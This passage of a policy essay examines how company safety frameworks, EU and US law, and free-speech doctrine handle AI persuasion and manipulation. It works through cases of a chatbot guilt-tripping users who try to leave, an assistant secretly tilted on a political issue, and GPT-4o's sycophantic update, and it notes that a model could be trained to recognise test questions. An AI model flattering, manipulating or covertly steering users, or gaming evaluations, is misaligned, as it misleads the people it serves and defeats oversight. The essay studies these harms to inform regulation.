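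OpenAI covers manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with both California's SB 53 and the EU's Code. The document defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Unlike the Code, it doesn't mention beliefs. For the other three risks, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and publishes three tiers for each. For manipulation, it describes its approach as "exploratory", publishes no tiers and prefers monitoring after release to evaluation beforehand.

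This does not seem to meet the Code's demand for measurable tiers. The public document only summarizes the framework that OpenAI has to send to the AI Office, so the full version may contain more. If it doesn't, the Commission could ask OpenAI why it can't set a tier for persuasion in 2026 when it measured persuasion in 2024.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A critical capability level is the ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, a model reaches this level if, "over the course of interactions", it can substantially and systematically change what people believe and do in certain "high stakes contexts". The change must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe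 scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

Google also calls its level exploratory and defines it without a number. But the company commits to testing new frontier models for this ability before their first external release, and Akbulut and colleagues have published experiments that could serve as such a test. The phrase "over the course of interactions" can cover gradual effects because it isn't limited to a single conversation. "High stakes contexts" is more restrictive. An election or a decision about medical treatment would probably qualify, but thousands of ordinary questions about housing might not.

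Anthropic also signed the Code, but the framework it published in December 2025 to comply with California's law concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The law doesn't require the framework to cover manipulation. Anthropic's most relevant public work is the study by Sharma and colleagues of distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude. The study is a form of monitoring after release, and it doesn't set a threshold at which the company would have to act.

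xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. Its August 2025 risk framework contains the kind of number that the others lack. The company would accept a model that was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. xAI set this limit to guard against loss of control. It would do little against manipulation, because a model can pass by writing only what it believes and still choose its facts to mislead.

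### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

OpenAI has good reason to prefer monitoring. A test can show how far a model moves people who agree to talk with it, but the risk also depends on who uses the model, how many people they reach and how many reply. In the earlier example of a text campaign, the model was equally persuasive each time, but the average effect depended on how many voters replied and kept talking, which the developer could not have learned from any test before release.

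Monitoring is also well suited to catching organised misuse. A company can notice hundreds of accounts asking for replies on the same political topic and shut them down, whereas an experiment with paid volunteers could not have revealed those accounts.

But the text of a conversation doesn't show whether someone changed their mind. To find out, the developer needs a comparison group, which is easier to arrange in a trial than after everyone has received the new model. Monitoring also starts after people have been exposed to the risk. If an influence operation runs in the last week of a campaign, the developer might find the accounts only after the vote. And if people can download the model's weights, they can run it where the developer can't see their conversations.

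The sycophantic version of GPT-4o illustrates what tests could add. Monitoring detected the problem only after release, whereas a test for sycophancy might have stopped the update earlier. Such a test would not have required guessing about malicious campaigns or election dates, since the problem was in the model's ordinary answers.

Dependence is harder to test in advance because it takes time to develop. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold models, people chatted every weekday for four weeks, which is already 20 business days without counting recruitment and analysis. A developer that releases a new model every few months could run a trial like this before some releases, but could not wait a year to see whether people were still attached.

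It would make sense to measure a model's persuasiveness and tendency to manipulate before release, and its reach and long-term effects afterwards. The Code already requires both evaluation and monitoring. OpenAI is probably right that monitoring is the better way to detect influence operations, but it should still measure what it can before release.

### What an acceptable level would be

A developer can ask whether a model gives a novice dangerous help with biological weapons beyond what a search engine offers, and can aim for no such help. Aiming for no persuasion is not sensible, because a model that never changed anyone's mind could not correct a false belief about vaccines or explain why a business plan will fail.

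Human ability also works poorly as a standard. Frontier models already beat elite debaters, so a rule that models must not out-persuade experts would cover assistants that hundreds of millions of people use today. Their lead came mostly from giving more information, which people also want from them. A useful tier would have to distinguish persuasion by accurate, balanced information from persuasion by other means. For example, testers could check whether people keep their new opinion after reading the best case for the other side.

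Even a good measure of persuasiveness doesn't account for how many people a model reaches. Suppose a developer sets a tier at a shift of 10 points per conversation. One model moves people by 9.5 points and has 400 million users, and another moves them by 12 points and has 1 million. If 1% of each model's users have one such conversation, the first model produces a total shift of 38 million points and the second only 120,000. The first model stays below the tier although its total effect is more than 300 times as large.

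Developers can correct this under the Code. Tiers must refer to capabilities, but they can also include estimates of risk, and the Code lists the number of users among the sources of risk. A developer could therefore set a lower limit for a model with more users. It would need to estimate how often people discuss politics with the model and how much an ordinary answer changes their views, and the second is still largely unknown.

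Any tier reintroduces a cut-off that the harm itself seems to lack, but the cut-off can still make sense. The danger of driving rises smoothly with speed, yet a speed limit is useful because drivers and police need to know when the rule applies. Similarly, a tier can set the point at which a developer adds safeguards without implying that harm begins there.

The comparison fails if the developer treats everything below the threshold as safe. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the levels poses an acceptable risk and needs no further safeguards. That is reasonable for a weapon that either works or doesn't, but less so for an effect that already occurs below the threshold and spreads across a billion people. In version 3.1, Google introduced lower levels for risks that are significant but not severe. These cover weapons and certain risks from the models themselves, and Google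 says it may add others. A lower level for manipulation, with light duties such as publishing test results, would suit a gradual harm much better than a single high level.

Competition creates another difficulty. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it considers whether similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are already available, since its own model would then add little risk. If five companies each reason like this about persuasion, all five can release their models, and nobody is responsible for the combined effect. At its July meeting, the taskforce discussed related clauses that let a developer change its safety approach because competitors have released potentially unsafe models. The AI Office insisted that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances.

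Google also recommends only moderate security for models that reach the manipulation level, partly because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. The extra time helps if people notice the harm, since fact-checkers can respond to false stories and voters can switch to another assistant. But they have little reason to do either if each answer is true and the slant is too slight to notice.

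### The four cases in Europe

The table assumes that each of the four cases takes place in the EU.

| Case | Article 5 ban | Harmful manipulation under the Code | Google's and OpenAI's public frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Unlikely, because the loss is small | No, unless the practice is very widespread | No, far too small |
| Companion | Possibly, for users who suffer serious harm | Doubtful, but public mental health is a separate systemic risk | Probably not |
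| Tilted assistant | Doubtful, because the harm is not to health or money | Probably yes | Not under Google's, unclear under OpenAI's |
| Campaign | No, if the arguments are honest | Depends on the meaning of "distortion" | Yes in principle, if the scale is large enough |

The chatbot in the sales case exploits the man's fear, so it probably uses a manipulative technique. But losing a few hundred euros is unlikely to be a significant harm unless he is poor. The retailer could also cite Recital 29, under which common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. That defence would fail if selling an alarm that barely works breaks consumer law, and consumer law would then be the simpler basis for a case.

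The companion case is more likely to fall under Article 5 than under any of the American catastrophe statutes. Guilt-tripping people who want to leave is a manipulative technique, and Article 5 covers psychological harm and harm that accumulates. The ban would still mainly protect the minority of users who become seriously dependent. The systemic-risk duties could also protect ordinary users, on public mental health grounds. But these duties fall on the model's developer, who may know little about the goodbye messages if the app's owner only rents the model.

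Company frameworks are weakest where no outsider misuses the model. Google treats manipulation as a misuse risk, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. A campaign that floods voters with messages might count as a threat actor. A companion company that wants its customers to stay longer is an ordinary business rather than a threat actor, and in the tilted-assistant case the developer itself is responsible. Monitoring for suspicious users would not help in that case, because every user would be behaving normally.

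The Code has no such restriction. A developer that secretly favours one side on rent control is trying to change a large population's beliefs in a way people can't reasonably detect, which is close to a central case under the Code's definition. The developer also has to give the AI Office the model's standing instructions and a description of the principles it is meant to follow. If the bias is in the instructions, the AI Office can read it. If the developer put the bias into the training data instead, to keep it secret it would have to omit it from the description and hope that no outside evaluator or whistleblower revealed it.

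OpenAI's monitoring is meant to address risks like the campaign's agents. OpenAI restricts political campaigning, so it can close the group's account even if every argument is honest and the campaign is legal. The group could then move to a company with looser rules, or to a model it can download and run itself.

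## How law could treat a harm that builds up gradually

According to premise 5 of the argument for a gap, the harm to society is greater than the sum of the individually actionable wrongs. If so, legislators need a different kind of rule, written for a harm with no obvious starting point.

### From individual effects to societal harm

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm from AI. LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023) summarises this account, which defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. A man suffers individual harm if the police wrongly prosecute him because of a biased facial recognition system. Collective harm is the sum of individual harms across a group of people with something in common. Societal harm goes beyond that sum, as when AI damages the democratic process or the rule of law.

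Small effects on individuals can become a large effect on society in several ways, and not all of them support premise 5. The simplest is addition. When the shopping assistant in the earlier example takes $5 from each user, the harm is just the total of those losses. The FTC can already add up small injuries to many consumers, so addition alone is no reason for a new law.

When effects interact, how much the effect on one person matters depends on what happens to everyone else. Suppose 10,000 undecided voters each ask a different friend how to vote and follow the advice, and the friends are as likely to favour one candidate as the other. Most of the advice cancels out, and one side typically ends up ahead by about 100 votes (the square root of 10,000). If all 10,000 ask the same assistant and it tips them all the same way, that side is ahead by 10,000, even though each voter still got only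 one piece of advice. A shared model can also make second opinions a weaker protection against bad advice, since a colleague may have got theirs from the same assistant.

The third route is damage to something people share, such as an election or trust in sources of information. Luminate's *The Data Delusion* compares harms from data with carbon emissions, because a neighbour's car and a factory on another continent affect a person more than that person's own emissions do. Elections are similar because people who never use a chatbot still live under the government that others elect.

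Neither consumer law nor catastrophe law in the United States is well suited to harm that builds up gradually. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) observes that Western ideas of harm often tie it to an individual, a particular action and a discrete moment. Consumer law doesn't require a discrete moment, but it still requires an injured consumer. The catastrophe statutes count many injuries together, but only if they come from a single incident.

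That requirement matches how many people think about AI catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh then describes an alternative in which smaller harms accumulate until they pass critical thresholds. People usually classify these smaller harms as ethical or social risks and leave them out of discussions of catastrophe.

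Kasirzadeh is writing about the collapse of civilisation, which is very different from a slanted answer about rent control, and nobody has located such a threshold for persuasion. But the idea helps explain how the effect can lack a natural threshold, as Premise 2 of the argument for a gap states, even though an election has one at half the votes. Individual opinions may shift gradually while the result that depends on all of them changes suddenly.

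### Half a point in a tied race

Suppose forecasters expect a tie between two candidates. Polls are imperfect and voters can still change their minds, so assume the final lead follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. Each candidate then has a 50% chance of winning.

Now suppose that a tilted assistant moves the expected lead by 0.5 points towards candidate A. A wins if the final lead is above zero, and the chance of that is

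Φ(0.5 / 4) = Φ(0.125) ≈ 0.55

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. A's chance has risen by about 5 percentage points. In an electorate of a million, half a point is 5,000 votes, or 2,500 people who switch sides.

None of the 2,500 has a claim in court, and neither does anyone else. The losing candidate can't show that the assistant changed the result, because in about 95 elections out of 100 it wouldn't have. But if the assistant had the same effect in 20 tied races, A's party would win one more of them on average.

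| Expected result before the shift | Standard deviation | A's chance before | A's chance after a 0.5-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 4 points | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Tie | 2 points | 50.0% | 59.9% |
| A loses by 4 points | 4 points | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| A loses by 8 points | 4 points | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The effect is large only in close races, and it is larger when the result is more predictable. It rises smoothly with the size of the shift, so even a shift of 0.1 points would have an effect of about 1 percentage point. A legislator who wanted to ban "decisive" influence would therefore find no threshold at which influence becomes decisive.

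Half a point is an assumption, since no study has measured how far an ordinary assistant with a slight political tilt moves votes.

### Objections to the fifth premise

Rival persuaders may cancel each other out. If A's campaign can move the lead by 0.5 points and B's by 0.3, the net effect is 0.2 points, worth about 2 percentage points instead of 5. This is a good objection for two campaigns with similar budgets, and it probably explains why most campaigning has small net effects. It is weaker for an assistant with most of the market, which has no rival of equal size. It also doesn't apply to trust. If both campaigns' agents make up statistics, the lead may not change, but voters have more reason to stop believing what they read than if only one campaign had done so.

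Older media did the same thing. Cable companies added Fox News town by town in the late 1990s, so the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan could compare towns that had it with towns that did not. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), they estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote in 2000 by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. That would move the lead by roughly twice as much, which is more than the assistant in the example would move it, and American law treats the channel's influence as ordinary politics.

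A defender of premise 5 could accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion, since British law requires broadcasters, though not newspapers, to treat political controversies with due impartiality. Fox News was also easier to scrutinise than an assistant is. Anyone could record and criticise its broadcasts, and most viewers knew roughly where it stood. An assistant writes each user a separate answer in private, and a user who sees one slightly one-sided answer has nothing to compare it with.

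The last objection, that no one can trace the cause, is correct for a single election. With a standard deviation of 4 points, a researcher would need about 250 comparable and independent races before an average shift of 0.5 points was two standard errors from zero. But the Fox News study shows that researchers can sometimes find a cause when a product arrives in different places at different times. A developer can do much better by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model and then asking their opinions. If people's agreement with a policy varies with a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a half-point difference by the same standard would take about 29,000 people in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

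So the premise holds, but it depends on the word "wrongful" in Smuha's definition. A campaign whose agents persuade 2,500 people with honest arguments has affected the whole country, but it is hard to say what it did wrong. The developer of the tilted assistant has produced the same effect by misleading people about where their information came from. I expect most people would call only the second case a harm to society.

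### Duties triggered by the number of users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, imposes its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks from the service, including risks to users' mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections. OpenAI will also have to undergo independent audits and provide access to data, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

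Counting users makes sense for this kind of harm because the total effect depends on reach, and reach is much easier to measure than the effect on each user. Officials don't have to wait for a victim or agree on what manipulation is. The same law can apply to products that didn't exist when legislators drafted it, as ChatGPT's designation shows.

The weakness of the EU's Digital Services Act is that legislators wrote it for services that find or host other people's content. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains that the search engine designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses with users. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have had a drawback too, because the law limits platforms' liability for what users post (a "safe harbour"), and ChatGPT writes its own answers.

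If a tenant asks the tilted assistant about rent control, the DSA's duties apply when it searches the web before answering, but may not apply when it answers with the same tilt from what it learned in training. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU as only part of its use.

The number of users is also a poor guide to how much each of them is affected. A companion app that 5 million people talk to every evening could do more damage than a search engine that 50 million people use to look up opening times. Lowering the threshold would cover the companion app, but also a great many harmless services. A regulator could instead count hours of conversation, which would be a closer measure of people's exposure, but companies would have to report a figure that outsiders can't easily check.

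### Rules on design, whatever the harm

Legislators can also ban or require particular features without asking whether anyone was hurt. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) give the best reason for doing so in *Digital Fairness Act*, where they argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, and that companies know far more than their customers do. Officials therefore have good reason to expect such designs from a company that earns more whenever people stay longer.

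California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the lighter versions. Operators of companion chatbots must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind any user they know is a minor to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a small injury can still be worth a lawsuit. But the statute doesn't forbid a chatbot from guilt-tripping an adult who says goodbye. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that clause.

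China's internet regulator went much further in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. Under the draft, providers may not design a service with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence. They must remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and they may not obstruct someone who wants to leave an emotional companion service. Services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must also undergo a security assessment. These thresholds are far lower than the DSA's 45 million users and much better suited to companion apps.

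The European Commission has proposed two laws since September. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), they are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September, would cover AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes the Act as requiring providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are very small, keep monitoring afterwards.

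Roeingh's example shows why the harm is hard to regulate one message at a time. A companion chatbot remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises to always be there. No single message is clearly harmful, but after months of such messages the child may rely on the chatbot and neglect friends. The provider has to predict when this will happen, and the same design could affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old quite differently.

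The proposal would also stop chatbots, by default, from using a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues offers little support for this rule, because memory had little effect on most outcomes, while warmth increased attachment. The participants were adults, and children may respond differently. Still, a provider could obey the rule and keep its chatbot's warmth, which mattered more in the trial. Roeingh points out that the proposal doesn't expressly address model training, which produces much of that warmth.

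The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would protect adults as well and replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would ban all traders from using online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A breach would count as unfair in itself. In the largest cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, so the text may change.

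Parts of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act suit gradual harm unusually well. According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, it would settle that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". Staying in a conversation with a companion would therefore clearly count. In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of their lost time, as Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. The FTC has no comparable method for valuing two minutes with a chatbot.

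Article 17 covers addictive features, including autoplay, endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI. Companies would have to let users switch off features that they designed to encourage compulsive use, or that they could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The second condition matters for AI models because training on users' approval can make a model clingy or flattering even if nobody planned it. A Chinese report on the leaked draft mentions AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong interaction (东方财富网, *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀*, 2026).

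An off switch is a weak remedy for dependence, though, because the people who most need it are the least likely to use it. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that the Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Among people who told the Commission they wanted action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in to such features. Domínguez de Olazábal expects the result to resemble cookie banners, with confusing settings that annoy everyone while protecting few people. In a companion app, it isn't clear what the switch would turn off, because people use the app for the simulated relationship itself.

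The separate list of ten banned designs may help more. It includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and a chatbot that answers "good night" with repeated pleas to stay does something very similar. The Commission could add to the list without a new law, and it would need to, because a company that automatically tests thousands of messages will find new ways to keep people talking faster than legislators can ban them.

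These rules were all written with shops, games and AI companions in mind. They are less suited to a model's political tilt, which isn't a feature that anyone can switch off.

### Monitoring a population, as with pollution

Nobody can prove which factory's smoke caused a particular case of asthma, and environmental law doesn't usually require that proof. Officials measure what comes out of chimneys and what is in the air, and set limits on both. They do this even where harm has no known threshold. The EU limits fine particles, for example, although the World Health Organization has found no safe level of them. That limit will fall to an annual average of 10 micrograms per cubic metre in 2030.

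Smuha draws on environmental law to propose a similar approach to AI, with mandatory impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to information and to go to court without proof of individual harm. The right to go to court would help the voters who never used the tilted assistant. They have no injury of their own to sue over, but they could ask a court to make the developer publish its assessment.

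A monitoring body could measure both how AI assistants behave and how they affect their users. To measure behavior, it could ask every major assistant the same few thousand questions each day and record how slanted the answers are, how often they flatter the user, and what happens when a simulated user tries to end the conversation. Daily tests might have caught OpenAI's sycophantic update, which was live for less than a week. To measure effects, the body could randomly assign a large panel of volunteers to different assistants and ask them every few months what they believe and whom they spend time with.

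The comparison with pollution doesn't help in deciding what to do with the results. Everyone would prefer less soot, but a 2-point shift in users' views on rent control could mean that they had learned something or that the assistant had misled them, and no test distinguishes the two as simply as weighing particles on a filter measures soot.

Measurement is also harder, because an assistant with a memory may answer a tester differently from someone who has used it for a year, and a developer could train its model to recognise the test questions. It would also be dangerous to let a government keep records of which assistants make citizens more or less favourable to its policies. A university or a legally independent statistics office would be safer, and publishing the questions from past rounds would let critics check for bias.

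### A lower tier in the catastrophe statutes

California, New York and Illinois could keep their definition of catastrophic risk and add a lower category that carries only a duty to report. A developer that already has to publish a safety framework would also test how far each new model moves people's opinions, in both directions on a set of public issues, and how people's use of the model changes over several weeks. It would publish the results. The state could fine the developer for failing to report, but not for high scores on these tests.

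This would be cheap for companies that already test their models for cyberattacks and weapons. It would also avoid the main problem with adding harm to democracy to the existing definition, which is deciding when persuasion becomes a catastrophe. A developer could report a shift of 9 points as neutrally as a carmaker reports fuel consumption, and legislators would learn whether the figure was rising.

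The reports' usefulness would depend on what the law required companies to test and which companies it covered. If it applied only to experiments that companies chose to run, they would have a reason to stop, so it would need to require a minimum set. If each company chose its own questions, nobody could compare the results. A test of the model alone would also miss what an app's owner adds later, such as instructions to sound hurt when a user leaves. Because the statutes' main duties fall only on the largest frontier developers, a small company that runs a companion app on a rented model would not have to report.

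A report protects people only if a journalist, a competitor or an attorney general reads it and acts. If a developer advertised its assistant as neutral but published a test showing that it clearly favored one side on rent control, the FTC would have a reason to investigate, which it otherwise lacks.

### The four cases under each design

| Case | Duties by number of users | Design rules | Population monitoring | Reporting tier |
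|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | No, unless the retailer is also a very large platform | Yes, under the Digital Fairness Act's ban on manipulative interfaces | No, too small to notice | No |
| Companion | Doubtful under the DSA, yes under China's lower threshold | Yes, strongly in China's draft and weakly in California | Yes, if the panel records time and relationships | Only if the tests cover warmth and long use |
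| Tilted assistant | Yes when it searches, doubtful when it doesn't | Probably not | Yes, this is the best match | Yes, if the tests compare both sides of an issue |
| Campaign | No, unless a very large service carries the messages | No, voters aren't its customers | It could detect a shift but hardly say who caused it | It would show the model's ability, but not how the group used it |

In the sales case, existing law covers the bad alarm but handles the man's fear badly. The European proposal would help somewhat with the fear, because it would recognise consumers as vulnerable when a misfortune or circumstance is grave enough to impair their judgement. It is unclear whether a burglary down the street would qualify. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to pressure, which suggests a lower threshold.

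No single legal approach covers both the companion and the tilted assistant well. Design rules work for the companion because its tactics are visible in the conversation. The assistant's tilt is visible only across many answers, so finding it takes measurement. The campaign case remains largely uncovered in every column, partly because an honest campaign may be doing nothing wrong.

### Waiting for proof of harm

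Some critics would adopt none of these designs yet. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) called "addictive design" a made-up category in a statement on the Digital Fairness Act. It argued that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows the listed features cause addiction. It also argued that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could just as well cover books and television.

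The critics' point about definitions is fair, and the evidence on chatbots gives them some support. Four weeks of using a warm model made no clear difference to people's loneliness or emotional health, and AI had no visible large effect on the 2026 midterms. A mistaken law would also do harm. Companies would build it into their products, small firms would struggle to comply, and legislators seldom repeal a rule that proves useless. But a design can wrong people without causing a diagnosable illness, as when a gym hides its cancellation form from its members.

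The stronger reply is that outsiders may be unable to produce the proof the critics want. Only the company knows how long each user talks, which versions of a message it tried and which one kept people from leaving. The public has a figure for heightened attachment among ChatGPT's users only because OpenAI decided to publish one. Requiring such evidence before passing any law in effect lets the company decide whether there will ever be one.

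This reply has limits too. Usage data without a comparison group can't show what the chatbot caused, and the argument could justify almost anything if legislators treated missing evidence as a sign of hidden harm. It supports a duty to collect and share evidence, such as the reporting tier or access for independent researchers, but not a ban on a feature that nobody has studied.

Legislators could make such a duty temporary. They might require trials for three years and state beforehand which results would lead to stricter rules, such as a lasting drop in the time users spend with friends. If the trials found no such result, the duty would expire, and the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

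## Free speech as a limit on every approach

A developer could go to court to challenge a duty to run persuasion trials or publish the results. In the United States it would invoke the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech" and protects companies as well as people. Developers could challenge any other rule on persuasion on the same ground, and some rules would survive much more easily than others.

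Rules against help with weapons are comparatively safe from First Amendment challenges. *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, includes fraud, defamation and speech integral to criminal conduct among the narrow categories that the First Amendment does not protect. In 1997, for example, a federal appeals court let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded that it had meant to help criminals. The First Amendment still protects a chemistry textbook, but a state that restricts instructions for making a nerve agent can point to deaths that don't depend on persuading anyone.

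When persuasion does harm, it does so by convincing people, but the Supreme Court doesn't accept that as a reason to restrict speech. A Vermont law barred drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor sales pitches to individual doctors, partly because the tailored pitches worked so well. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck the law down and wrote that a state may not quiet speech because the state finds it "too persuasive".

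Political speech gets the strongest protection. In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the Court unanimously overturned Colorado's ban on paying people to collect signatures for ballot measures, because talking to voters about political change is core political speech. Even lies have some protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court sided with a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. The tilted assistant and the campaign's agents write true statements about politics, and a state would find those even harder to restrict than lies.

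### Who is speaking

If a chatbot's answers weren't speech, legislators could regulate them as they regulate products such as brakes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida lawsuit over a child's suicide, Judge Anne Conway wrote in May 2025 that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to the free-speech centre at Middle Tennessee State University. But she also let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, so a court might protect the answers for the users' sake even if the chatbot has no rights.

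FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis cursory, and the law professor Clay Calvert argued in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that she was wrong. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, because the company had no automatic right to appeal at that stage and the case later settled. As Lawfare describes the scholarly debate, some would protect a model's output only if a human is closely enough involved in it, while Benjamin Wittes argued that existing doctrine already protects it.

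The developer could also claim to be the speaker. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show and how to arrange them. It left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to what users do. Masnick reports on the blog Techdirt that after the dispute returned to Florida, the trial judge again treated content moderation as protected speech in June 2026, but did not decide the case for either side without a trial. xAI went further in a suit against Colorado's AI law, arguing that developing a model is expressive, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

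Awkwardly, a developer that deliberately tilts its model's answers on rent control has a better claim to protection than one whose model picked up the same tilt by accident, because the deliberate tilt is an editorial choice. The companion's goodbye messages may have a weaker claim if software selected them only because they kept people talking. But to defend the tilt as its own expression, the developer would have to admit choosing it, which it hid from users.

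In the campaign case, the political group chose the message and approved the material. It has the same speech rights when it uses software as when it uses a printing press, so it hardly matters whether a model can speak.

### Content, design and consent

Courts are most suspicious of rules that depend on what a message says. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that such rules usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws meet this standard. Rules that apply regardless of what a message says usually face intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy.

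In September 2026, a Montana law on election deepfakes failed strict scrutiny. The law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). A political committee had sent out flyers that added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates. The court accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found that the law was not narrowly tailored and discriminated by viewpoint (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). It stopped the state from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer, a former legislator (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026), but not against anyone else. The ruling suggests that a law forbidding honest arguments would have little chance of surviving a similar challenge.

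Legislators could do more about how the campaign's agents reach people. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down an exception for collectors of government debt from the federal ban on robocalls to mobile phones, but left the ban in place, even for political calls. A law that required consent before an automated agent starts any text conversation, political or commercial, would have a similar justification. It would greatly reduce the campaign's reach without restricting what the agents could write to people who consented.

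The distinction between rules that depend on content and rules that don't also matters for companion apps. An official enforcing a ban on guilt-tripping users who say goodbye has to read the messages and judge their content. A rule that the app must end the session when the user says goodbye requires no such judgement. A cap on the length and speed of answers would also apply regardless of content, but a court would probably reject it as too broad.

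States have had more success with rules for children. In August 2026, a judge refused to block California's law on addictive feeds for minors and called a personalised feed a "mirror" of the user's interests, not speech (Stanciuc 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). In June, a federal appeals court had ruled in favour of Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media, as Masnick and Gellis report. California has also enacted a law requiring AI companies to build in safeguards against teenage suicide and self-harm (Law360, *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*). Feeds are an imperfect comparison for AI companions, because a feed rearranges other people's posts and a companion writes new sentences. The Supreme Court also protected children's access to violent video games in 2011.

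A ruling for a state doesn't always settle the speech question. xAI failed to block Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge thought the balance of interests strongly favoured the state. But the judge also held it against xAI that the company waited almost three months to sue, which Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises. The decision is therefore a poor guide to other AI laws.

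### Commercial speech and required reports

Commercial speech, which mainly means speech proposing a transaction, gets less protection than political speech, and misleading commercial speech gets none. The retailer's chatbot in the sales case is trying to sell an alarm, so the First Amendment would hardly protect a false claim about it. The companion's plea to stay is harder to classify, because it keeps a customer in the app without offering anything for sale. An answer about rent control falls outside the main definition of commercial speech because it doesn't propose a transaction.

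A duty to publish information also regulates speech, because it makes a company say something it might prefer not to. Courts are most lenient with required commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", a standard from *Zauderer* (1985). In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply that standard to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, because the notices concerned abortion.

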